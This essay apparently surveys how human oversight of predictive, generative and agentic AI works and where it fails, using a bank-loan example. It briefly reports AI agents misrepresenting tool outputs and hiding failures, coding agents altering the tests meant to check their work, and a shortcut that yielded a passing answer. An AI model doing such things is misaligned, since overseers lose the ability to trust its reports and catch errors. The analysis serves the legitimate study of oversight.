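# Human Oversight of Generative and Agentic AI: Why Review Is Hard and Whether It Can Be Governed

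## What a person reviews in predictive, generative and agentic AI

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses "human oversight" broadly to mean the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence how the system runs or what effects it has. Many laws and company policies rely on such oversight. Usually, a person reviews the system's output and accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. This practice developed around software that returned a score or a recommendation. Organisations now also use systems that write free text and systems that carry out long series of actions, and researchers disagree about whether human review can still be effective for these systems. To understand the disagreement, it helps to know what the reviewer sees and what has already happened by the time they see it.

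### One loan, three systems

Predictive AI returns a score, label or ranking for a defined question. A bank might use it to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default. A loan officer sees the estimate, say 12 percent, next to the application file, and nothing further happens until the officer approves or refuses the loan. What counts as an error is fairly clear. One repaid loan cannot prove a 12 percent estimate wrong, but the bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones over thousands of loans, and the officer can spot a wrong input in a single file, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. The bank can also reconsider a mistaken refusal, though by then the applicant may have lost the house. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes oversight of such systems as checking whether a single output is correct. It adds that even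 this was not easy, because the techniques that made predictions more accurate also made them harder to explain.

The bank then has a chatbot draft the letter that tells the applicant the outcome. This is generative AI, a system that produces open-ended text, code, images or other content. The officer now reviews a page of prose. The process pauses if the bank requires the officer to press "send", but not if the chatbot answers applicants directly on the website. Errors also become harder to define, because open-ended output often has no single correct answer to check against, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. The letter might state the wrong interest rate, or give a reason for refusal that the bank never had. Fabricated content that reads as fact is called hallucination. The letter might also be accurate in every sentence but leave out the applicant's right to complain. So the officer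 has to check each claim against the file and also notice what is missing. The officer can easily discard a faulty draft, but can't undo sending it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists sending communications among its examples of irreversible actions, along with making payments and permanently deleting data.

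Finally, the bank hands the whole job to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools. The agent gathers payslips and bank statements, updates the customer's record and pays out the loan, pausing only where it has been programmed to. The bank's engineers choose what the officer sees: a closing summary, a log, or a series of permission prompts, each requiring a person to approve or refuse one action.

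Agents can also make a new kind of error, in which the outcome is right but a step taken to reach it is wrong. For example, an agent might pay the correct sum to the correct applicant but open another customer's file along the way. IMDA therefore separates erroneous actions (a payment of the wrong amount) from unauthorised ones (a payment that skipped a required approval). Some steps are also harder to undo than others. The bank can restore a changed address if it kept the old one, but it may never recover a payment, and editing a database does not cancel the obligations created by a signed loan contract.

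Real deployments do not always fit one of these descriptions. IMDA reports that Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, built an agentic system that reads clients' tax filings, property documents and dividend statements and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff review the work at set points, including after the system assesses the income documents, and the system has no authority over credit or the acceptance of clients. Although the system is agentic, the final reviewer receives a document, much as with the chatbot's letter. The type of technology matters less to the reviewer than which effects can occur before they make a decision.

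### How an agent gets from a goal to a payment

IMDA describes an agent as a set of components built around a model, usually a large language model. Instructions define the agent's role and limits, and memory stores information from earlier steps or sessions. Planning is the model's ability to output a series of steps for a task. Tools connect the model to other systems. Each use of a tool, known as a tool call, can turn the model's text into an action such as a database entry or a bank transfer.

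The cycle that joins these parts is simple. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a description of the company's coding agent, starts with software that combines the user's request with other instructions into a text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. In the second case, OpenAI explains, the agent software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, and this repeats until the model stops requesting tool calls. In the bank, a run might go like this:

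1. The software sends the model the bank's instructions, the officer's request to complete the application, and a list of available tools.
2. The model outputs a short plan and requests its first tool call, which fetches the applicant's payslips.
3. The payslips show a monthly income of 3,100, while the application form says 3,900. The software adds this result to the prompt.
4. Because of the mismatch, the model requests the applicant's bank statements.
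5. The statements show 800 a month from a second employer. The model requests a change to the income field in the customer's record.
6. The record now matches the form, so the model requests the payment. Once it has gone through, the model writes a closing message to the officer.

If the payslips had shown 3,900, the fourth and fifth steps would not have occurred. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the same loop in general terms. The system infers a next step, uses a tool and observes the result, which then shapes the following step. An officer who approved the plan at the second step therefore approved something less definite than the list above, which nobody could have written until the run was over.

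Because each step depends on the last, an early mistake can also affect every step after it. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that hallucinates an inventory figure early on, so later steps order far too much or too little stock. In the bank example, suppose the first tool call had fetched the payslips of a different customer with the same name. Each later step could look sensible given the one before, and the officer who receives the final permission prompt would see a consistent record and a payment that matches it, with no sign that the payslips were wrong.

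The officer also cannot rely on the agent's closing message. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools and produced reports that concealed failures. Zhu and Cai conclude that verification has to compare the observed state of the world with the goal and the applicable rules, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. For the loan, that means checking the payslips and the account.

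The model only requests a tool call; the surrounding software, which Zhu and Cai call the harness, executes it. The harness is the natural place to pause for review because it can hold back the payment whatever the model outputs. Instructing the model in the prompt to ask first is a weaker safeguard. IMDA warns that safeguards of that kind can be bypassed or "forgotten".

### In the loop, on the loop, and after the fact

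People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses it for real-time feedback that guides or corrects a system. Mitchell and colleagues also include people who label data. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a stricter, causal test. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process finishes by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux compare being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch.

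A simple way to apply the test is to ask what happens if the officer does nothing. The officer is in the loop if the payment waits for a signature, and on the loop if it goes out after ten minutes unless someone objects. The screen might show the same two buttons in both cases. Baum and Laux note that an influential scale of automation levels, published in 2000, treats the move from required approval to a time-limited veto as one more increment, even though the person now plays a different kind of causal role.

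A third arrangement is review after the fact, in which an auditor reads last week's logs and finds payments that should not have gone out. Baum and Laux class this as a delayed form of being on the loop. The auditor can correct future behaviour but not the decision already made. A later review can still stop payments that have not yet gone out, as when the bank holds them all until a Friday review. Baum and Laux's taxonomy also allows for a person who sets limits beforehand, such as a ceiling on the sum the agent may pay, and revises them with experience.

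*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and one that tends to become rubber-stamping as volume grows. Monitoring is more efficient, but it depends on people staying alert, and their attention fades over time. Reviewing overall performance scales well but reveals harm to individuals late, and for agents this review requires a record of actions rather than predictions.

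All of these forms of oversight can apply to one loan. The agent might need a signature before making a payment, change records while an officer watches, and fetch documents with only a weekly audit. Whether the bank "has a human in the loop" therefore depends on which step is meant.

A person can also be in the loop without reviewing well. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In their hospital example, a radiologist detects a false result, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. A loan officer who clicks "approve" on every prompt has a way to intervene but may not have monitored the system, assessed the risk or made a decision. Baum and Laux do not consider such a person an overseer, because they reserve the word for someone prepared and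 positioned to monitor and intervene. Their definition is narrower than ordinary usage, in which a required signature counts as oversight, but their underlying point holds under either definition, since a person can sign without reviewing anything.

### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA sorts oversight arrangements for agents by how often the agent has to wait for a person. The right-hand column below applies IMDA's four levels to the bank.

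| Level in Singapore's framework | When a person must approve | The loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | The officer approves each document request, each record change and the payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent gathers documents freely, then asks before changing the record and before paying |
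| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying above a set amount | The agent pays small loans itself and asks about large ones |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never; audits may follow afterwards | The agent completes the loan, and an auditor may read the log |

The levels' names can mislead, because a person gives far more approvals at the level called "human operates" than at the one called "human approves". Three of the four levels put a human in the loop for at least some actions, so a company can truthfully say that its agent has a human in the loop whether the agent requires approval for every click or only twice a year.

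IMDA cites an earlier scheme, Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which has five roles for the user, one more than IMDA's: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Collaborators and consultants both review the agent's plan, but a collaborator can edit it directly and take over the work, whereas a consultant comments on it and leaves the agent to regenerate it, perhaps with no means of taking control.

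*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a highly capable agent can be designed to ask before each step. IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. An unsupervised agent that can only read public documents may pose less risk than a closely supervised one with access to the payment system.

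Organisations can assign different levels to different tasks. Dayos, a business-software company whose account appears in IMDA's framework, scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits of a sample. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. These levels matter more as agents run for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working autonomously for longer.

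### What the review is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers who require a human rarely say what they want that human to do, and they list nine possible roles. Some of these have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down or preserving a job. For the bank, the three most important purposes are catching errors, protecting the applicant, and establishing who is responsible.

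Error correction is the most familiar purpose of human review. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the accusations in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the reviewers' effect precisely, but a 44 percent error rate after human review is still poor.

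Protecting the person affected by a decision is a different task. Some hold that letting a machine alone make a significant decision is an affront to dignity, however accurate the decision is. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human matters because they can help the applicant, for example by hearing about an unusual circumstance, giving a reason or letting the applicant contest the outcome. This purpose is easy to overlook with agents, because the officer who delegates the task gets the prompts and the log, while the applicant gets neither. Zhu and Cai therefore distinguish affected people from the person or institution that delegates, and hold that affected people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy.

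Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately answer for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without these, the person becomes a "liability sponge", a term the researchers M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang use for someone who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. An example from before the current wave of AI is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The display showed which station controlled the steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the same navigation system across its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of similar scapegoating in AI, where failures are often outside the reviewer's control.

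An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the bank makes an officer sign every payment, it will always have someone to hold responsible for a bad one. Yet an officer who signs three hundred a day may catch very few errors, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A weekly audit of the agent's log could uncover a fault that no single payment would reveal, but it might not help an applicant the agent turned down earlier that week. An appeals officer could help that applicant a great deal, but would almost never see the loans the bank should have refused, because hardly anyone appeals against receiving a loan.

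## The view that human review suits predictions but not free-form text or agents

A loan officer who checks one default estimate at a time has a manageable job. Many researchers and practitioners believe it stops being manageable when the officer has to check pages of prose or an agent's long run of tool calls. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reviewing an output before it takes effect works only under four conditions. The output is small enough to take in, there is a standard to check it against, the system pauses at a clear point, and a person can judge cases as fast as they arrive.
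2. Predictions often meet all four conditions.
3. Free-form text usually fails the first two, because it is long and has no single right answer.
4. Agents can fail all four. They take many steps, can reach a correct result by a wrong route, do not always pause, and act faster than people can read.
5. Human review therefore suits predictions, but organisations cannot rely on it for free-form text or agents.

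This argument has several supporters, who draw the line in different places. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, state the contrast between predictions and text most explicitly. They consider human review workable for a tool that returns a score, but "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks police forces might give to general-purpose models. Mitchell and colleagues describe oversight getting harder in three stages, from predictions to text to agents, but they want to support reviewers better, not abandon review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces the problem to the usual oversight arrangements, which were all based on the assumption that a person receives a classifier's output.

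In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call the general approach of the EU AI Act arguably appropriate even for generative AI, but think agents strain it. A practitioner's article on Mondaq makes a narrower claim, calling the human in the loop obsolete only for agents that are both complex and able to do serious damage.

The four conditions are necessary, but review of predictions can fail even when all of them hold. A rival view starts from this possibility.

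### Why text and code are hard to check

A bank that builds a model to predict defaults must first define a default, and that definition also determines what counts as a correct prediction. Free-form text has no comparable definition of a correct answer. Relins and Birks point out that a writer can state the same fact in countless valid ways, combine correct facts through faulty reasoning, or leave out evidence that matters. Suppose one summary of an applicant's file opens with a missed payment and another opens with nine years in the same job. Every sentence in both may be accurate, yet a loan officer could reach a different decision depending on which summary they read.

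Code is at most a partial exception. Programmers can run automatic tests on it, but the tests cover only what whoever wrote them thought to measure. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its tests was frequently still unfit for use.

In a preprint on generative AI in fields where errors have serious consequences, Naito compares reviewing generated text with supervising physical automation. A factory supervisor can rely on criteria that someone else has fixed, such as a maximum pressure, while a supervisor of generated text has to compare it with a standard in their own head.

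Errors in fluent prose are also hard to see. A colleague who has misunderstood a case often writes a muddled report, which gives the reader some warning. Relins and Birks argue that this warning disappears with language models, whose prose is coherent whether or not it is right. In support, they cite a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not test whether professional reviewers miss errors in fluent reports.

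Asking the model to explain its answer does not solve the problem. Relins and Birks cite research by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's step-by-step reasoning often leaves out the factors that determined its answer. If the bank's chatbot gives low income as the reason for a refusal, the officer cannot tell from the explanation alone whether income affected the decision.

The most serious objection is that a full check removes the benefit of using the tool. Relins and Birks argue that when a tool produces a risk score, the person has a separate job, which is to add context the tool lacks and decide whether the score makes sense. When the tool writes an analysis, it does the person's own job. To find an error, the reviewer must either already know the correct analysis, which makes the tool redundant, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the tool was meant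 to save.

This view is too strong as a general claim, because checking a text is often much less work than writing it. An officer can check the interest rate, the sum and the reason in a one-page letter against the file in a minute or two. If the system summarises a 300-page case file and gives page references, the officer can still check each sentence of the summary quickly. But to find out what the summary left out, the officer has to read the file, which takes more than six hours at 300 words a page and 240 words a minute. So Relins and Birks are right about tasks where the main danger is omission or slant, but much less so about tasks where the reviewer can look up each claim.

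### What agents add

An agent's reviewer may have to check everything the agent did, and the record of that can be far longer than its answer. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs four others that write code, run code, read files and browse the web. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The five agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to produce two city names. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

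When an agent directs other agents, called subagents, information can also get lost in the handovers between them. Passi and Singh note that one agent may fail to request something it needs or may pass on only part of the information it has. An officer might find nothing wrong in any single agent's log.

A wrong step behind a correct answer is also easy to miss. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, and the team noticed the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. *Human oversight of agentic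 systems in practice* (2026) concludes more generally that users need to review both an agent's output and the steps that produced it, which is one more check than a prediction needed.

Agents' speed makes both checks harder. The trade publication SiliconANGLE (2026) observes that organisations govern through meetings, approvals, audits and legal reviews, which take hours to months, while an agent can go badly wrong before anyone can arrange a meeting. Watching the agent live is faster, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the reviewer needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. If an AI agent processing a loan suddenly opens the applicant's bank statements, it might be accessing data it doesn't need, or it might be resolving a mismatch in the payslips.

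Some harm also comes from a sequence of steps that each look harmless. Suppose the bank's agent finds that an applicant earns 800 a month from a second job. It drafts a query about her income and emails it to the payroll office of her main employer. Both steps are routine, but together they reveal the second job to an employer that may not have known about it. An officer who saw only the recipient and the subject line in the permission prompt would have had little reason to refuse.

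Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small, real example in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. Claude found suitable products and adjusted its stock, but it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. Someone approving those discounts one at a time might have seen each one as a small courtesy.

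### Stop buttons and rollbacks

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill-switches or rollbacks will work reliably as a fallback when a reviewer cannot approve an agent's every action in advance. A kill-switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so its designers have to specify those events beforehand, which is often impossible for an agent working in new situations. A rollback returns the system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state once the agent has taken an irreversible action.

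The objection to kill-switches applies best to automatic ones, because an officer with a manual stop button does not need a list of triggers. The officer still has to notice the problem in time, and stopping the agent halfway can create new problems if the payment has gone out but the record has not yet changed. The objection to rollbacks holds only for actions the bank cannot reverse, such as sending an email. Gardhouse and colleagues base their objections on how these tools work rather than on trials, and they say only that the tools might fail.

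They add that even effective oversight can impose a significant burden and undermine the main reason for using an agent, its autonomy. Passi and Singh likewise say that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Unlike the other objections, this one concerns the burden of review rather than its reliability. A bank could reasonably accept a slower and more expensive agent for large loans, but whether it would do so for all loans depends on how much review work the agents create.

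### A worked example of the review load

The number of reviewers an organisation needs is easy to estimate:

reviewers = agents × tool calls per agent per hour × share sent to a person × minutes per review ÷ 60

The following figures are invented for illustration. A bank runs 50 agents, each of which makes 20 tool calls an hour. One call in ten goes to a person, who takes two minutes to decide. Of the 1,000 calls made each hour, 100 therefore need review, which takes 200 minutes, so the bank needs more than three reviewers working without breaks. Each of them would make 30 decisions an hour, or 240 in an eight-hour day. The table changes one number at a time.

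| Change from the base case | Requests per hour | Minutes of review per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 10 agents, not 50 | 20 | 40 | 0.7 |
| 60 tool calls an hour, not 20 | 300 | 600 | 10 |
| Every call goes to a person | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.3 |
| One call in 100 goes to a person | 10 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds per review | 100 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 10 minutes per review | 100 | 1,000 | 16.7 |

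The load is proportional to each number, so a bank that makes its agents three times faster needs three times as many reviewers unless it also sends reviewers a smaller share of the calls or gives them less time for each. The share is a policy choice and the easiest number to change. The bank can cut the load by a factor of ten by sending one call in 100 to a person, provided it can tell which ones to send.

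The time per review is the least certain number. Two minutes may be enough to confirm a payee and a sum. If the reviewer had to read a log as long as the one from Magentic-One before each decision, a review would take 30 minutes and the bank would need 50 reviewers, one for every agent. A reviewer with a queue of 100 requests an hour is likely to skip the log and keep to two minutes.

Four reviewers give the bank enough capacity on average, but agents would still have to wait because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. Under the usual simplifying assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and randomly varying review times), an agent would wait about two minutes on average before a reviewer opened its request. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait to about 24 seconds, but each reviewer would then be idle a third of the time.

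### Evidence from software teams

Software developers offer the clearest evidence on volume, because their tools record every change and review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the shared code.

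The company came close to the target in April 2026. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

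The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their percentage. If the figures for volume and coverage start from the same months, then for every 100 pull requests at the outset, of which 11 had no human review, there were later 310, of which about 99 had none, a ninefold increase.

All this fits the fourth condition well, but it does not show damage. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that a steady merge rate means little once review has become more lenient, and that a low revert rate can miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

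These results could mean that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, that the human reviews that disappeared had caught little, or that the damage takes longer to appear than the study could observe. The remaining reviewers also seem to have kept reading, since pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging. The study covers one company with no limit on its spending on AI tools, so reviewers elsewhere may face a smaller increase.

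*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a project in which line-by-line review was never realistic. A woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform she could not have written herself, covering tasks such as scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

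She kept control by other means. She approved or revised the agent's proposed approach before it wrote any code. A second agent did most of the technical review, and she then tried out the result on a private test version of the platform. The coding agents had no access to live data, and nothing reached the live system without her approval.

This worked well for features she could see and try, but less well for things she could know about only through other software. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. In the most consequential incident, a monitor misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that adding automated reviewers shifted part of the oversight problem to judging what each reviewer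 had observed, which the operator now had to do. Their study covers a single case with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether this arrangement led to fewer defects than another would have.

Ferris and Bonilla also argue from history that losing line-by-line review need not mean losing control. In the 1950s, the FORTRAN compiler began translating programs into machine code automatically. Programmers could no longer practically check every instruction, and over the following decades they came to rely on proofs, standard test suites and verified compilers. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A compiler translates a precise program, whereas a coding agent has to guess what a vague request means and may change the tests meant to check its work.

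### What review costs

Human oversight makes up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for business leaders. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB reports the figure accurately in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times.

This percentage covers only variable costs, however. McKinsey counts computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent as fixed costs and leaves them out. If fixed costs made up half of the total, oversight would account for 35 to 38 percent of it. The percentage also depends on how many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, the task uses. Tokens account for most of the remaining variable cost, at 20 to 25 percent, and a customer-service agent uses relatively few of them. McKinsey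 says that token costs are significant for tasks such as writing code, where the same amount of oversight would make up a smaller share. It does not explain how it arrived at the figure or how many banks it looked at, so the number is best treated as a consultancy's estimate for one kind of work.

McKinsey's other figures weaken the claim that oversight destroys an agent's value. McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20 percent of agents' runs when banks take on new customers. In its illustrative example of opening an account, two to four human teams oversee five to seven agents, and the cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. If those figures are roughly right, a bank can pay for a good deal of human review and still save money.

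### How well the dividing line holds

The four conditions are more convincing than the division into three types of AI, because many systems are easier or harder to review than their type suggests. Plenty of generative AI is easy to review. An officer who sends eight AI-drafted letters a day can spend ten minutes on each, or 80 minutes in total. The letters are short, the officer can check most of what they say against the file, and nothing goes out until the officer sends it. Agents can also meet the conditions if they have a narrow task, or if they work slowly and stop before each important step.

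Some predictive systems work too fast for anyone to review their output. A bank that scores card purchases for fraud has to accept or decline each one while the customer waits. The Mondaq article lists the Flash Crash, the sudden fall in US share prices in 2010, among earlier cases in which automation outpaced the means of controlling it, and the trading software of that time did not use language models.

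Salamone, in *In Defense of Keeping a Human in the AI Loop*, draws the line by use instead. He thinks predictive maintenance, anomaly detection and document summarisation can run with little or no human involvement, while customer service and content generation need a person. He therefore treats two generative uses, summarising and writing, differently. But the name of a task is not a reliable guide to how much review it needs either. Relins and Birks describe a summary of a police incident report that seems like a minor administrative convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. How much review a text needs depends on who uses it and for what, and the person who generated it may not know.

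Pan's proposal deals with this better because it bases review on an action's consequences. People would judge suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients, while an agent with tight permissions would assemble documents. This reduces the share of calls that reach a person, which is the easiest number to change in the calculation above. However, the bank must recognise a consequential action when it occurs, which is harder when the harm comes from a series of ordinary actions.

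Organisations can also check only a sample of outputs. Suppose the bank's chatbot sends 1,000 letters a week, 20 of which contain a serious error, and an officer reads 50 chosen at random. The officer has roughly a 64 percent chance of finding at least one bad letter in the first week, and will almost certainly find a persistent fault within a month. The bank can then correct the chatbot and write to the people affected. But the officer will see, on average, only one of the 20 bad letters each week, so sampling helps the bank estimate how often the chatbot fails but prevents few individual failures. That may be acceptable for letters the bank can correct later, but not for large payments it cannot recover.

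## The view that human review was already unreliable and must be redesigned

Some researchers hold that people were already bad at checking predictions, even when they had only one number to check. In Michigan, 44 percent of the fraud accusations that involved a human reviewer were still wrong. These researchers agree that an agent is harder to check than a score, but they dispute the assumption that human review worked before free-form text and agents. If they are right, agents make an old problem worse, and a bank cannot solve it by going back to simpler software. The bank has to redesign the reviewer's job, or show that the review works before relying on it.

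### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic version of this case is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considers process plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they see the operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge argues that automation can make the difficult parts of the job harder by removing the easy parts.

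One reason is that operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner when taking over. Takeovers also tend to happen when the plant is behaving abnormally and needs an operator of more than average skill.

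Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant, because they learn how it behaves by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Even an expert needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to learn this. Someone who has to take over quickly from a computer must make decisions with very little information.

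Watching a system and calling for help is harder than it seems. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

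Bainbridge's most serious point is that a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She calls this an "impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no one can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

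These operators resemble an officer who watches a loan agent more than one who reads a default estimate, because their process keeps running unless they step in. The comparison is imperfect because a plant's instruments measure quantities with known safe ranges, such as pressure, while much of an agent's log is text. But that difference makes the officer's job harder. Bainbridge's paper analyzes other people's studies, and technology has changed a great deal since she wrote it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remain.

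### How people use a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, as when a loan officer overlooks a forged payslip that the system did not flag. In an error of commission, the person follows the software's wrong advice despite evidence against it. An officer might refuse a loan because of a high risk score, even though the file shows that the debt behind the score belongs to someone else.

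Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws on a long line of research into the errors people make when they use automated aids. In one experiment he cites, by Skitka and colleagues (1999), people carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was reliable but not perfect. People without it monitored better. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

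A second experiment is closer to the loan officer's job. Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict, with the help of a risk score, how defendants would behave before trial or whether borrowers would repay. Green acknowledges that such advice can make people's predictions more accurate. But the participants could not tell how accurate the score was, and when they departed from it, they usually made their predictions worse. They also used the score in racially biased ways.

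Both experiments tested earlier systems that raised alerts or returned scores, so neither shows how well people review generated text or agents. Their participants were also not experienced professionals. However, Green notes that other studies have found automation bias among experts, and that it persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

Explaining the score does not reliably help. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong or the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

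Evidence from the field is more mixed. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges have often erred in the other direction, by overruling advice to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Reviewers can therefore help, and the evidence better supports calling human review unreliable than calling it useless.

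A short calculation shows how the same reviewer can improve one system and damage another. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops), and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more wrong recommendations than they spoil correct ones. For example, if a reviewer catches 40 percent of wrong recommendations and spoils 5 percent of correct ones (invented figures), review reduces errors only when more than about 11 percent of the system's recommendations are wrong.

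| Tool | Errors per 100 cases before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 2 | 4.75 | 7.75 |
| Poor | 30 | 12 | 3.5 | 21.5 |

With the accurate tool, the reviewer improves results overall only if they wrongly override fewer than about 2 percent of correct recommendations. This calculation counts every error equally, which a bank may not want. If a bad payment costs far more than a delayed one, the bank might accept several needless delays to stop one bad payment.

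### Why Green thinks oversight policies do harm

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 are proposed or enacted laws, eight are guidance documents, and ten concern disputed risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice and child welfare.

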